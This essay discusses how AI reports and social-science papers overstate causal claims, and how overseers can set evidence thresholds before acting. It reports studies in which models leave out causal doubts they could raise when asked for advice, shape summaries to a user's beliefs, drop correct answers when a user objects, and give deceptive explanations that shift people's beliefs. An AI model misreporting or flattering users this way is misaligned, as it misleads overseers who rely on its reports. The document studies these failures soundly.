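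## When AI reports overstate causes and readers believe them

An AI report may claim that "the drug doubles the risk of a bad outcome" without enough evidence, either because the model can't recognize a confounder or because it can but leaves it out of the report. The overseer sees the same sentence in both cases, but the remedies differ. A different request may be enough to get a model to report a confounder it can recognize, while a model that can't recognize one needs a better method or help from someone who knows the hospital ward.

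Most tests of causal reasoning use questions that are explicitly about causes. At work, people usually ask the model for a plan, a summary or meeting slides, and may not mention causes.

### Asking for advice instead of analysis

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) compared the two kinds of request using six scenarios about companies that adopt generative AI. In one, consultants took 40% less time to write reports after their firm introduced AI tools. This doesn't show that the tools caused the drop, because the firm may also have improved its workflow.

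In the academic version of each scenario, the prompt told the model to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships, while in the practical version it asked for management advice. Four models answered each version ten times, which made 480 answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as showing causal caution if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as a confounder or reverse causation. A vague "please consider carefully" scored 1.

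In a second round, Okumura repeated the practical prompts and followed each answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column of the table gives the share of incautious answers that the models then replaced with cautious ones.

| | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt | Recovered when asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
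| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 71% |

The follow-up sentence did not mention confounders or any other specific problem, so the models must have been able to think of such problems themselves. Their first answers left out objections they could have raised.

It is less clear why the models left out their doubts. Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful makes them hold back doubts when a user wants a recommendation. But in five of the six scenarios, the practical prompt also left out the data. For example, one academic prompt reported that a department held fewer meetings and completed more tasks after adopting AI agents. The practical prompt said only that a company wanted to adopt agents, and asked where to start. The model had not seen the department's results, because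 each prompt began a new conversation. A model that answered with a plan may have been too quick to assume that agents would help, but it had not misread any evidence.

Only 1 of the 200 answers to those five practical prompts showed causal caution. The sixth practical prompt, about the consultants, included the 40% figure and asked "How should we judge this?" Of the 40 answers to that prompt, 34 were cautious. The difference could be due to the missing data, the request for a recommendation, or both. A new experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same figures in every prompt and changing only what the user asks for.

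The experiment also used only Japanese prompts about AI in the workplace, and each model's 60 answers per condition covered only six questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers. Okumura checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were for Opus 4.7's own practical answers. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 17%, but they could affect smaller differences between models. Caution was the right response in every scenario, so the experiment could not test whether a model was too cautious.

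Overseers can most safely conclude that these models usually criticized a causal claim when asked to, but often did not when asked for something else.

### Causal wording in research papers

Researchers overstate causes too, and AI systems now summarize their papers for other people. In an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured how common such overstatement is. They examined 194,631 social science articles that used only *cross-sectional* data, which capture people at a single point in time and generally can't establish causes.

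According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts. The yearly rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. The 2024 rate ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research, according to Silicon Canals. Causal language was also more common in higher-ranked journals.

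The researchers used AI to detect the causal wording. GPT-4o labeled a set of articles, and the researchers compared its labels with those of expert coders. They then trained a smaller language model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to classify the whole collection. GPT-4o's flags were mostly correct, but it missed causal wording more often than it flagged wording incorrectly, so the researchers think 46% is slightly too low.

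A detector undercounts whenever it misses more cases than it wrongly flags. Suppose 500 of 1,000 abstracts use causal language, and a detector finds 425 of them but wrongly flags 22 others. It would report 447 abstracts, or about 45%, when the true figure is 50%.

The comparison with experts tested GPT-4o's labels, and the smaller model could have added its own errors. Some articles may also not have belonged in the collection, since two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had designs that justified their causal wording, so the 46% figure is better evidence of how often such articles use causal language than of how often they use it wrongly.

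The rise since 2000 is also a detection, and nobody can tell from the counts what caused it. Journals may have begun to reward bolder claims, or business research, where causal wording is most common, may have become a larger share of the articles.

Research on AI itself has a similar problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 185 claims from papers about how AI models work internally. About 54% used wording that readers could take as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict a fact from a model's internal activity and then write that the model "encodes" the fact. Some readers will take this to mean that changing the activity would change the model's output, which the researcher did not test. The paper attributes this wording to a lack of agreed terms and does not conclude that the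 experimental results are unreliable.

### What people and models take from an abstract

Isch and colleagues studied the effect of causal wording on 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. In the main comparison, each person read one of 28 real abstracts in one of four versions and summarized what the study showed. GPT-4.1 summarized the same material. The figures in the table come from Silicon Canals' account.

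| Version of the abstract | People's summaries with a causal claim | GPT-4.1's summaries with a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71% | 99% |
| Original, plus a note that this design cannot establish causes on its own | 64% | 42% |
| The same, plus AI feedback about the problem | 59% | 30% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 50% | 90% |

Rewriting the abstract helped people most, while GPT-4.1 responded much more to the note. The fall from 71% to 64% among people who saw only the note was not statistically significant. This contrast suggests that a warning that works on a model may not work on the person who reads the model's summary, although the researchers did not design the experiments to rank people against models.

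People were also asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence. Readers of each of the three altered versions agreed less than readers of the original, but on average they still agreed. When people were asked whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome, none of the altered versions made a significant difference to the answers. A separate group who gave their opinions before reading anything held much the same beliefs, so people seem to have held most of their causal beliefs before they read about the study.

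These readers were not social scientists, as far as the researchers know, and a pharmacist reading about a drug might respond differently.

Isch and colleagues also had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarize 100 articles each. When the prompt asked for plain language or for the real-world significance of the findings, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When the prompt asked for caution, the average rate of these claims fell to 5%, although GPT-4.1 did not improve. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made no detectable difference. Requests for plain language or real-world significance are ordinary, though newer models may respond differently. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* points out that people increasingly learn about research through AI.

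*Narrative License*, a page by the researchers' lab at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that models may also describe the same paper differently depending on what the user believes. Similarly, some models abandoned correct causal answers when a user objected. An overseer who wants an accurate summary should avoid revealing which answer they would prefer.

A warning in the source does not always stop a model from overstating causes. In an earlier test, Carro and colleagues asked models to write headlines for abstracts that reported only correlations. When told to write as a journalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced more causal headlines for abstracts stating that correlation does not imply causation than for abstracts with causal wording. The difference was only 2.4%, and the model dates from 2024.

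Asking a model to be cautious can also remove the causal claim but leave the confident tone. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) studied explanations that models wrote using three days of data from people's personal devices. The models usually kept events in the right order. Their main faults were naming causes that the data did not support and sounding too sure. Prompts that restricted the models to the evidence reduced unsupported causes more consistently than overconfidence.

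### Explanations that hide errors

AI reports usually explain their conclusions, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that such explanations can make mistakes harder to spot. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and asked them to mark each one as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and the third saw only an explanation by a language model.

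| What people could consult | Average time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 72% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 65% | 81% |
| An AI explanation | 25 seconds | 87% | 40% |

The estimates in the last column follow from each group's acceptance rate and overall accuracy, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy was similar because people who read AI explanations accepted nearly all of the correct answers, which made up for the many wrong ones they also accepted. An organization that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy could easily miss how many wrong answers they accepted.

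The explanations were one-sided because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations that argued both for and against each answer might do less harm. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. The effect was strongest for answers that combined several pieces of information, such as an article's main finding, and much weaker for simple facts, such as a study's location.

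All of these answers were detections, because a reader with the article could look for the right answer in it. For a causal conclusion, there is often no such passage to check, so the overseer may be even more tempted to rely on the explanation. This is my inference from the experiment, which did not test causal conclusions.

A false verdict can also be more persuasive when it comes with a false explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing feedback from an AI. When the AI labeled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by about 0.7 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.3. When the AI labeled a true headline as false, belief fell by 1.7 points, and an explanation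 lowered it by a further 0.7.

Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The comparison with bare labels doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that explanations add persuasive power. The explanations came from GPT-3, a very old model that writes far less fluently than current ones.

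People found explanations less convincing when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. But a logically valid explanation can still have a false premise. For the harmless hospital drug, an AI might write: "Patients on the drug did worse. They were otherwise like the other patients. So the drug harmed them." The second sentence is false, and an overseer can discover that only by checking how ill the patients were.

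### The case against banning causal words

Overseers could forbid AI systems from using words like "causes" unless they have evidence from a randomized trial. Many journals have similar rules for researchers. Critics argue that such rules hide causal assumptions without removing them.

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 1,170 articles from 18 leading health journals. The most common word for linking a supposed cause to an outcome was "associate", which appeared in 46% of abstracts. Yet over half of the reviewers, most of them trained in fields such as epidemiology and statistics, thought that "association" implied at least some causation. In 44.5% of the articles, the recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the sentence describing the findings.

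The general public may not distinguish between "causes" and weaker wording either. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University about the painkiller Tylenol and autism. Participants agreed at similar rates that Tylenol use "causes" autism, "increases risk" of it, or has "a mere link" to it, but those with a college degree were less likely to agree with "causes". Some participants may have ignored the wording and given their general opinion of Tylenol.

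Cautious wording can even protect a weak study from criticism. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) asked 142 psychology researchers and doctoral students to rate hypothetical studies described in either openly causal language or ambiguous terms such as "predicts". Participants rated the ambiguous versions as better designed and thought they supported policy recommendations at least as well.

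Suppose researchers find that children with better early math skills do better at school later, and recommend teaching math earlier. The advice makes sense only if early skills *cause* later success. If a critic points out that family income could explain both, the researchers can reply that they claimed only a "predictive" relationship. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues call this a motte-and-bailey strategy, after a castle whose defenders retreat from an exposed courtyard to a fortified mound. They do not think researchers usually do it to mislead.

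In the experiment by Isch and colleagues, rewriting the abstracts led to fewer causal summaries but did not change readers' predictions about interventions. Similarly, ambiguous wording did not reduce support for policies among the psychologists. An overseer who makes an AI replace "causes" with "is associated with" will get a more accurate sentence but may make the same decision. It would be better to let the AI state the causal claim openly, along with the assumptions it depends on. Arif (2026) makes a similar argument in *Seven myths about causal inference in ecology*, that debates should focus less on labels and more on whether the assumptions are credible and clearly stated.

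### What to ask for in a report

An overseer can ask for the design and the assumptions in the same passage as the conclusion, where a reader is less likely to miss them. A report on the hospital drug might contain these four statements:

- **Design:** We compared the existing records of 1,000 patients. Nobody assigned the drug at random.
- **Finding:** 30% of patients on the drug had a bad outcome, compared with 15% of the others.
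- **Assumptions:** The drug explains this gap only if the two groups were equally ill beforehand and the records are complete.
- **Conclusion:** We have not checked how ill the patients were, so we do not know whether the drug causes harm.

A doctor on the ward could immediately reject the first assumption, because the drug usually goes to severe cases. The sentence "the drug is associated with bad outcomes" would not have prompted the doctor to mention this.

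The overseer should also arrange a separate causal review. Okumura recommends having one AI agent propose an action and another check the causal reasoning behind it, so that the reviewer is not under pressure to support the proposal. Nobody tested this arrangement in the experiment, where the models reconsidered their answers in the same conversation, but it takes little effort to try. The overseer can give the reviewer the data, the design and the causal claim, but leave out the recommendation and the first model's arguments for it.

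An AI's explanation can make people less watchful, so the overseer can ask for rival explanations and the exact records or passages to check, rather than a verdict. Short passages worked well for people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, but for complicated conclusions the reviewer should also have the full source.

The overseer should occasionally give the reviewer a sound conclusion from a good trial, to check that it doesn't object to everything. A person should also compare the report's findings with its recommendation. If the findings mention only an association but the recommendation is to withdraw the drug, that recommendation depends on a causal conclusion that hasn't been defended in the report.

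## How much evidence to require before acting

Even after every practical check, an overseer will often be unsure whether an AI's report is right and must still decide whether to act. A simple probability argument seems to favor requiring more evidence for causal conclusions than for detections.

### A claim and its parts

Suppose an AI reports that patients on the hospital drug have more bad outcomes, and that the drug is the cause. After a recount, the overseer is 95% sure that the association is real, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is the cause if it is. The chance that both parts of the report are true is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. Even if the overseer were more confident about the cause, this chance couldn't be higher than 95%, because the whole report can be true only if the association is real.

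This argument compares a causal conclusion only with a detection it contains, not with other detections. If a large randomized trial raised the second number to 98%, the whole report would be 93% likely to be true, while a good detector's flags may be right only 15% of the time when the target is rare. An agent that has tested its proposed fix by experiment, as some did in *ACED*, may also deserve more trust than a detector nobody has audited.

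Some causal conclusions don't include a detection, because a drug can do harm even when the records show no association. Suppose an association has a 20% chance of being real. If the association is real, the drug has a 50% chance of being harmful, and if it isn't, the drug has a 20% chance. The overall chance that the drug is harmful is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, or 26%, which is higher than the 20% chance that the association is real.

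An overseer can also apply the argument twice by mistake. The 47.5% already accounts for confounders and other rival explanations, so halving it again because "this is only a causal claim" would count the same doubt twice and give about 24%.

### When the odds are good enough

A probability alone does not tell anyone what to do. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is true, *B* the gain from acting on it if it is true, and *C* the loss from acting on it if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. The average result of acting is

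pB − (1 − p)C

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is above zero:

- pB > (1 − p)C
- p(B + C) > C
- p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the hospital is considering a further study of the drug. If the drug is harmless, the study wastes 1 unit of money and effort. If the drug is harmful, the study leads the hospital to stop using it, for a gain of 20 units. The study is therefore worth doing if the chance of harm is above 1/21, or about 5%, and a 47.5% chance is far above that.

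Suppose the hospital is considering withdrawing the drug immediately. Withdrawal spares patients harm if the drug is harmful, but deprives them of a treatment that may help them if it is not. If the gain and the loss are equally large, the threshold is 50%, and 47.5% is not quite enough. The same evidence for the same claim therefore justifies one action and not the other. If the possible harm were death and the possible benefit a slightly faster recovery, *B* might be four times *C*. The threshold would then fall to 20%, and the hospital should withdraw the drug.

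The same test applies to detections. Suppose an AI is 95% likely to be right that a scan shows a tumor, but the proposed operation would do 30 times as much harm to a healthy patient as good to a sick one. Operating is justified only if the probability of a tumor is above 30/31, or about 97%, so the surgeon should wait for a biopsy.

The formula is only as accurate as the values used for *B* and *C*, which usually depend on other causal conclusions. For example, if patients would switch to another drug that does the same harm, withdrawing the first drug would not reduce the harm, even if the overseer is certain that the drug causes it.

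### Hill's case for action

Hill ended the 1965 lecture with this problem. In principle, he said, scientists should judge the evidence without regard to what depends on the verdict. But doctors in occupational medicine usually want to act, and this leads them to adopt "differential standards before we convict". He gave three examples:

| Evidence | Action it could justify |
|---|---|
| Relatively slight | Restricting a drug for morning sickness |
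| Fair | Replacing an oil that probably causes cancer in a limited number of workplaces |
| Very strong | Making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar |

All three actions depend on causal conclusions, but Hill would have required very different amounts of evidence for them. He ranked them mainly by how much harm or injustice a mistake would do, which is *C* in the formula. He added that even the third kind of action, which requires very strong evidence, doesn't have to wait until every critic has been answered.

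Hill's first example also shows how easily someone can underestimate *C*. He thought restricting the morning-sickness drug would do "no great harm" if the suspicion proved wrong. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* objects that he had no support for this and dismissed what the women might want. It also notes that Bendectin, a popular morning-sickness drug, was later withdrawn and then rehabilitated. If *B* is 9 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 10%. If untreated sickness is bad enough to make *C* 9 as well, the threshold rises to 50%. An overseer should therefore ask the people who would be harmed by a mistake how bad that harm would be.

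Phillips and Goodman, who wrote that paper, consider this part of the lecture more important than the nine viewpoints. They would let officials ban an easily replaced chemical on a 50-50 chance that it is a hazard. They criticize both regulators who wait for statistical proof of harm and precautionary rules that restrict something until it is proven safe, because both approaches settle the question by default when evidence is lacking. Keeping things as they are is also a decision, and it has its own downsides. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* similarly accepts that officials may ban an unimportant food additive on weak evidence, without first deciding whether it causes harm.

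### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions seem to need no causal conclusion. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two officials. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which makes sense only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast.

They express the difference in a formula. If *X* is the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff, the effect of a little more *X* on the payoff is

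dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which may depend on the outcome. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so the official needs a forecast of *Y*. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, multiplied by how much the action changes it. This term is zero for umbrellas because they do not affect the rain. A rain dance has no direct value in this example, so it is worth doing only if it brings rain.

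An overseer can often act on a detection alone when the decision is like taking an umbrella because rain is forecast. That decision still relies on the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, which is easy to overlook because nobody needs a study to establish it. In a hospital, staff may not know whether the corresponding action works.

Kleinberg and colleagues' own medical example shows this. Hip and knee replacements are painful and take months to recover from, so surgery does little for someone who dies soon afterward. The researchers used insurance records from Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period, compared with about 4% of all patients. In a simulation, giving the high-risk patients' operations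 to other eligible people avoided 10,512 futile operations a year, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died in that period.

The researchers had to deal with two causal questions, even though they call this a pure prediction problem. First, surgery can kill patients, so they left out deaths in the first month. Second, the patients at highest risk might also have been those whom surgery would help most. The researchers checked signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, and found that they did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because a patient's number of visits does not show how much an operation would help.

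The same kind of assumption can enter an ordinary decision unnoticed. Suppose a ward has 100 places for close monitoring and an AI correctly sorts 200 patients into two groups:

| Group | Bad outcomes without monitoring | Bad outcomes that monitoring would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high-risk patients | 60 | 5 |
| 100 medium-risk patients | 30 | 15 |

A manager who gives the monitoring places to the high-risk group will prevent 5 bad outcomes instead of 15. The forecast is accurate, but the manager has wrongly assumed that monitoring helps the highest-risk patients most. Before acting on a detection, an overseer can ask what the action is supposed to change and what evidence there is that it will.

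### How drug safety monitors divide the work

People who monitor drug safety have long separated detection from causal judgment. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to databases such as the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System. Analysts search the reports for *signals*, such as a suspected side effect that appears more often in reports about one drug than in reports about others. A signal justifies an investigation, but it doesn't establish that the drug caused the effect.

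The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences brings together regulators, companies and academics to write guidance on drug safety. According to its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), staff usually decide first which signals are most urgent, then check whether each is credible, and then, if the science warrants it, evaluate it formally with independent data. The European Medicines Agency makes a similar distinction in a list of possible AI topics for work with the American regulator. It puts finding signals in the medical literature under "signal detection" and causality assessment under "signal evaluation".

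CIOMS bases the amount of human oversight on whether an error in the decision could seriously harm people and whether the AI works alone or with a person. It does not recommend a stricter standard for every causal output. Under this approach, an AI that detects side effects in reports and automatically discards the rest may need closer supervision than one that suggests causes to a doctor.

One example in the CIOMS report is an AI model that judges whether a drug caused a reported reaction. A company trained it on 50,000 past cases and tested it on another 20,000. The model found 90% of the cases that medical experts had called drug-related, and the experts agreed with 78% of the cases it flagged. For every 100 cases that the experts blamed on a drug, the model would therefore find 90 and flag about 25 others that the experts had not blamed on a drug. The report notes that the project covered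 only one type of report, collected after the drugs were on sale, for which automation carried a lower risk. The scores also measure only agreement with the experts, who may have been wrong themselves.

Another example is a signal detection task that includes a causal judgment. Researchers studied reports of suspected reactions to galcanezumab, a migraine drug. Their AI-based method identified other medicines the patients were taking and removed reports in which one of those medicines was already known to cause the reaction. This eliminated 13% to 20% of the signals, depending on the comparison drug, and could save reviewers a lot of work. But if a patient takes two drugs that both cause dizziness, removing the report because of one hides evidence against the other. An overseer should therefore have someone check a sample of the removed reports, even though the task is labeled as detection.

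### Language models and suspected drugs

Two recent studies tested language models on individual reports. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* asked four models to rate 337 suspected drugs in 55 cases on a standard scale that includes "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". The best combination of model and prompt matched the experts' majority verdict 80% of the time, but always answering "unlikely" would have matched it 61% of the time.

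On a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of correct flags, the same combination scored 0.79 for drugs that the experts considered probable causes and 0.90 for those they considered unlikely, but only 0.29 for those they considered possible. An overseer most needs help with these middle cases. The researchers concluded that the models could help sort reports but should not make decisions independently.

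Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with an easier question in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*. They gave models 50 reports that each listed several drugs, and asked which drug was the main suspect. In the 45 reports that the experts could assess, the models chose a drug on the experts' list 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 87% for pharmacy students and 78% for the people who had filed the reports.

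More than half of those 45 reports had at least two acceptable answers, which made the task easier. Choosing the most likely cause from a list of drugs is also different from deciding whether any of them was responsible. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person's causal judgment is better than a model's. A safety office could reasonably use such a model to decide which reports a specialist reads first, since a mistake in the order does little harm if someone eventually reads the rest.

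Regulators have not settled on detailed rules. In January 2026, EMA and its American counterpart published ten principles for using AI throughout a drug's life. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that under these principles, validation, risk reduction and oversight depend on the context in which the AI is used. In notes from a February meeting with industry, EMA (2026) called the CIOMS report an important foundation for future guidance. EMA launched a survey in May to prepare question-and-answer guidance, and expects to consult the public on a draft in spring 2027. Companies have asked for the guidance to cover human oversight and what drug-safety inspectors will expect.

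### The price of waiting

Demanding much more evidence for all causal conclusions would prevent some mistakes, but it would also delay actions that help people. Suppose withdrawing a drug would gain 80 units if the drug is harmful and lose 20 if it is not, and the chance of harm is again 47.5%. Withdrawing it now would gain 0.475 × 80 − 0.525 × 20 = 27.5 units on average.

The hospital could instead run a study that costs 1 unit and settles the question, then withdraw the drug only if it is harmful. If no patients came to harm in the meantime, this would be worth 0.475 × 80 − 1 = 37 units, so waiting would be better. But if half of the possible gain were lost because patients kept taking the drug during the study, waiting would be worth only 18 units. The two options are equally good when a quarter of the gain is lost. An overseer who asks for more evidence should therefore also ask how long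 it will take and what will happen to people meanwhile. The hospital may also be able to suspend the drug while the study runs.

Waiting for more evidence before acting can lead to many deaths, as research on air pollution suggests. Xiao Wu and other researchers studied 16 years of data on 68.5 million Americans on Medicare. They concluded that reducing fine particles in the air by 10 micrograms per cubic meter would lower the risk of death by 6% to 7%. They estimated that tightening the American limit from 12 to 10 micrograms would save about 143,000 lives in ten years.

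Suppose an official gave this causal conclusion only a 47.5% chance of being right, and expected cleaner air to save no lives if it was wrong. Each year of delay would still result in about 6,800 more deaths on average. The official would have to weigh those deaths against the cost of cleaner air, and the estimate of 143,000 could be too high even if the particles do kill. But having only observational evidence is not a sufficient reason to wait.

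### An AI reviewer that looks for flaws

The same study was a test case for Cox's AI tool for reviewing causal claims (Cox 2023, *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*). Cox first asked ChatGPT about the study. After discussing its design and Hill's viewpoints, ChatGPT concluded that the study provided "strong evidence" for its causal claims. Cox then asked how the researchers could improve the technical quality of their results section, including its treatment of causality. ChatGPT responded with possible problems, such as omitted confounders and errors in measuring people's exposure to pollution.

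Cox built the tool to get this kind of detailed criticism more reliably, and his reasons are sensible. Drawing causal conclusions from observational data is hard for authors and reviewers, many of whom don't use the best available methods. Language models can also lose track of a long paper. The tool is a script that feeds ChatGPT one question at a time and stores the answers. It reviews the study's design before the analysis, the analysis before the results, and the abstract last, so that its advice on the abstract can reflect any weaknesses it has found.

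For the air pollution study, the tool produced a long table of limitations and recommendations, which included making the claims more self-critical and proposing "a more measured policy recommendation". Some of the criticisms may be right. But the tool is instructed to list limitations, and a study can have many limitations and still provide strong evidence. ChatGPT's favorable verdict is consistent with its list of flaws, although someone who read only the list might think the study was weak.

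Some flaws make a real effect look smaller. The tool repeatedly flagged errors in estimating people's exposure. Suppose that 1,000 people breathe dirty air and have a 20% risk of a disease, while 1,000 others breathe clean air and have a 10% risk. If the records randomly put 200 people from each group in the wrong one, the recorded risks will be 18% and 12%, and the risk ratio will fall from 2 to 1.5. Such random errors would be a reason to suspect that pollution is more dangerous than the study found. An overseer should ask an AI reviewer which way each flaw would push the result, and by how much.

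A model can produce objections as easily as mechanisms. Cox also asked two models about a paper that attributed 12.7% of childhood asthma in the United States to gas stoves. Both suggested reverse causation. Google's Bard proposed that children with asthma might be more likely to use gas stoves because the stoves make their symptoms worse, which Cox rightly found less plausible than ChatGPT's version. Those were 2023 models. Newer ones would probably avoid such a blunder, but their objections could be more fluent without being more important.

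Doubt can also benefit some groups, such as the chemical manufacturers whose trade association has publicized Cox's tool. A rule requiring near-certainty for every causal conclusion would give them an easy way to prevent action, because someone can always suggest an unmeasured confounder, as Fisher did when he proposed that a gene might explain both smoking and lung cancer. Hasty action can benefit companies too. For example, a drug company gains if a hospital withdraws a competitor's drug on weak evidence.

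### Testing the three answers

An overseer could apply a stricter standard to all causal conclusions, the same standard to both kinds of claim, or a standard that depends on the evidence and the planned action. In this comparison, the first option requires an 80% chance of being right for detections and 95% for causal conclusions, the second requires 80% for both, and the third uses the threshold C/(B + C). The probabilities and thresholds in the table are invented, except in the second and third rows, which repeat the earlier hospital example.

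| Claim and proposed action | Chance it is true | Threshold for this action | Stricter for causes | Same for all | Depends on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug do worse; watch them more closely | 95% | 20% | Act | Act | Act |
| The drug harms patients; run a study | 47.5% | 5% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| The drug harms patients; withdraw it | 47.5% | 50% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
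| A trial finds that the drug harms patients; withdraw it | 90% | 50% | Wait | Act | Act |
| A blurred scan shows a tumor; remove the organ | 85% | 95% | Act | Act | Wait |

The stricter standard for causes blocks a cheap study and keeps a drug in use after a trial has found it harmful, but allows surgery based on a blurred scan. The uniform standard stops the drug, but still blocks the study and allows the surgery. Changing the 80% and 95% thresholds would fix some cases and create errors in others, because the right thresholds for these actions range from 5% to 95%.

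The third answer was bound to do best here because its own formula determines which decisions count as correct. An overseer may struggle to use it in practice. Few people can estimate to within ten percentage points the chance that a causal conclusion is true, and *B* and *C* may be guesses. Someone who already wants to withdraw the drug can choose numbers that justify doing so.

This is the best argument for the first answer, at least as a default. An AI report may reach hundreds of readers who will use it in ways its author cannot foresee. If nobody knows what action will follow, it is sensible to require the causal premises and some independent evidence before including a claim like "the drug doubles the risk." But overseers who worry only about causes may neglect to audit detections, which is a useful warning from the second answer.

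An organization can make the third answer harder to abuse by sorting its actions into a few classes, each with its own standard of evidence. A hospital might allow staff to start a study on slight evidence, require fair evidence to change a default prescription, and require very strong evidence to withdraw a drug that many patients depend on. The organization should set these standards before anyone sees the AI's conclusion, and review them if the stakes change. Like CIOMS's approach, this would apply the strictest standards to decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

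Under such a system, a causal conclusion and a detection must reach the same probability to justify actions with the same stakes, but the causal conclusion will usually need more evidence to get there. In the hospital example, the association has a 95% chance of being real, so the conclusion that the drug explains it can't be more than 95% probable. For that conclusion to pass a 90% threshold, the overseer would need to be about 95% sure that the drug explains the association if it is real, because 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. No amount of evidence about the cause could get the conclusion past a 97% threshold until someone had checked the records again.
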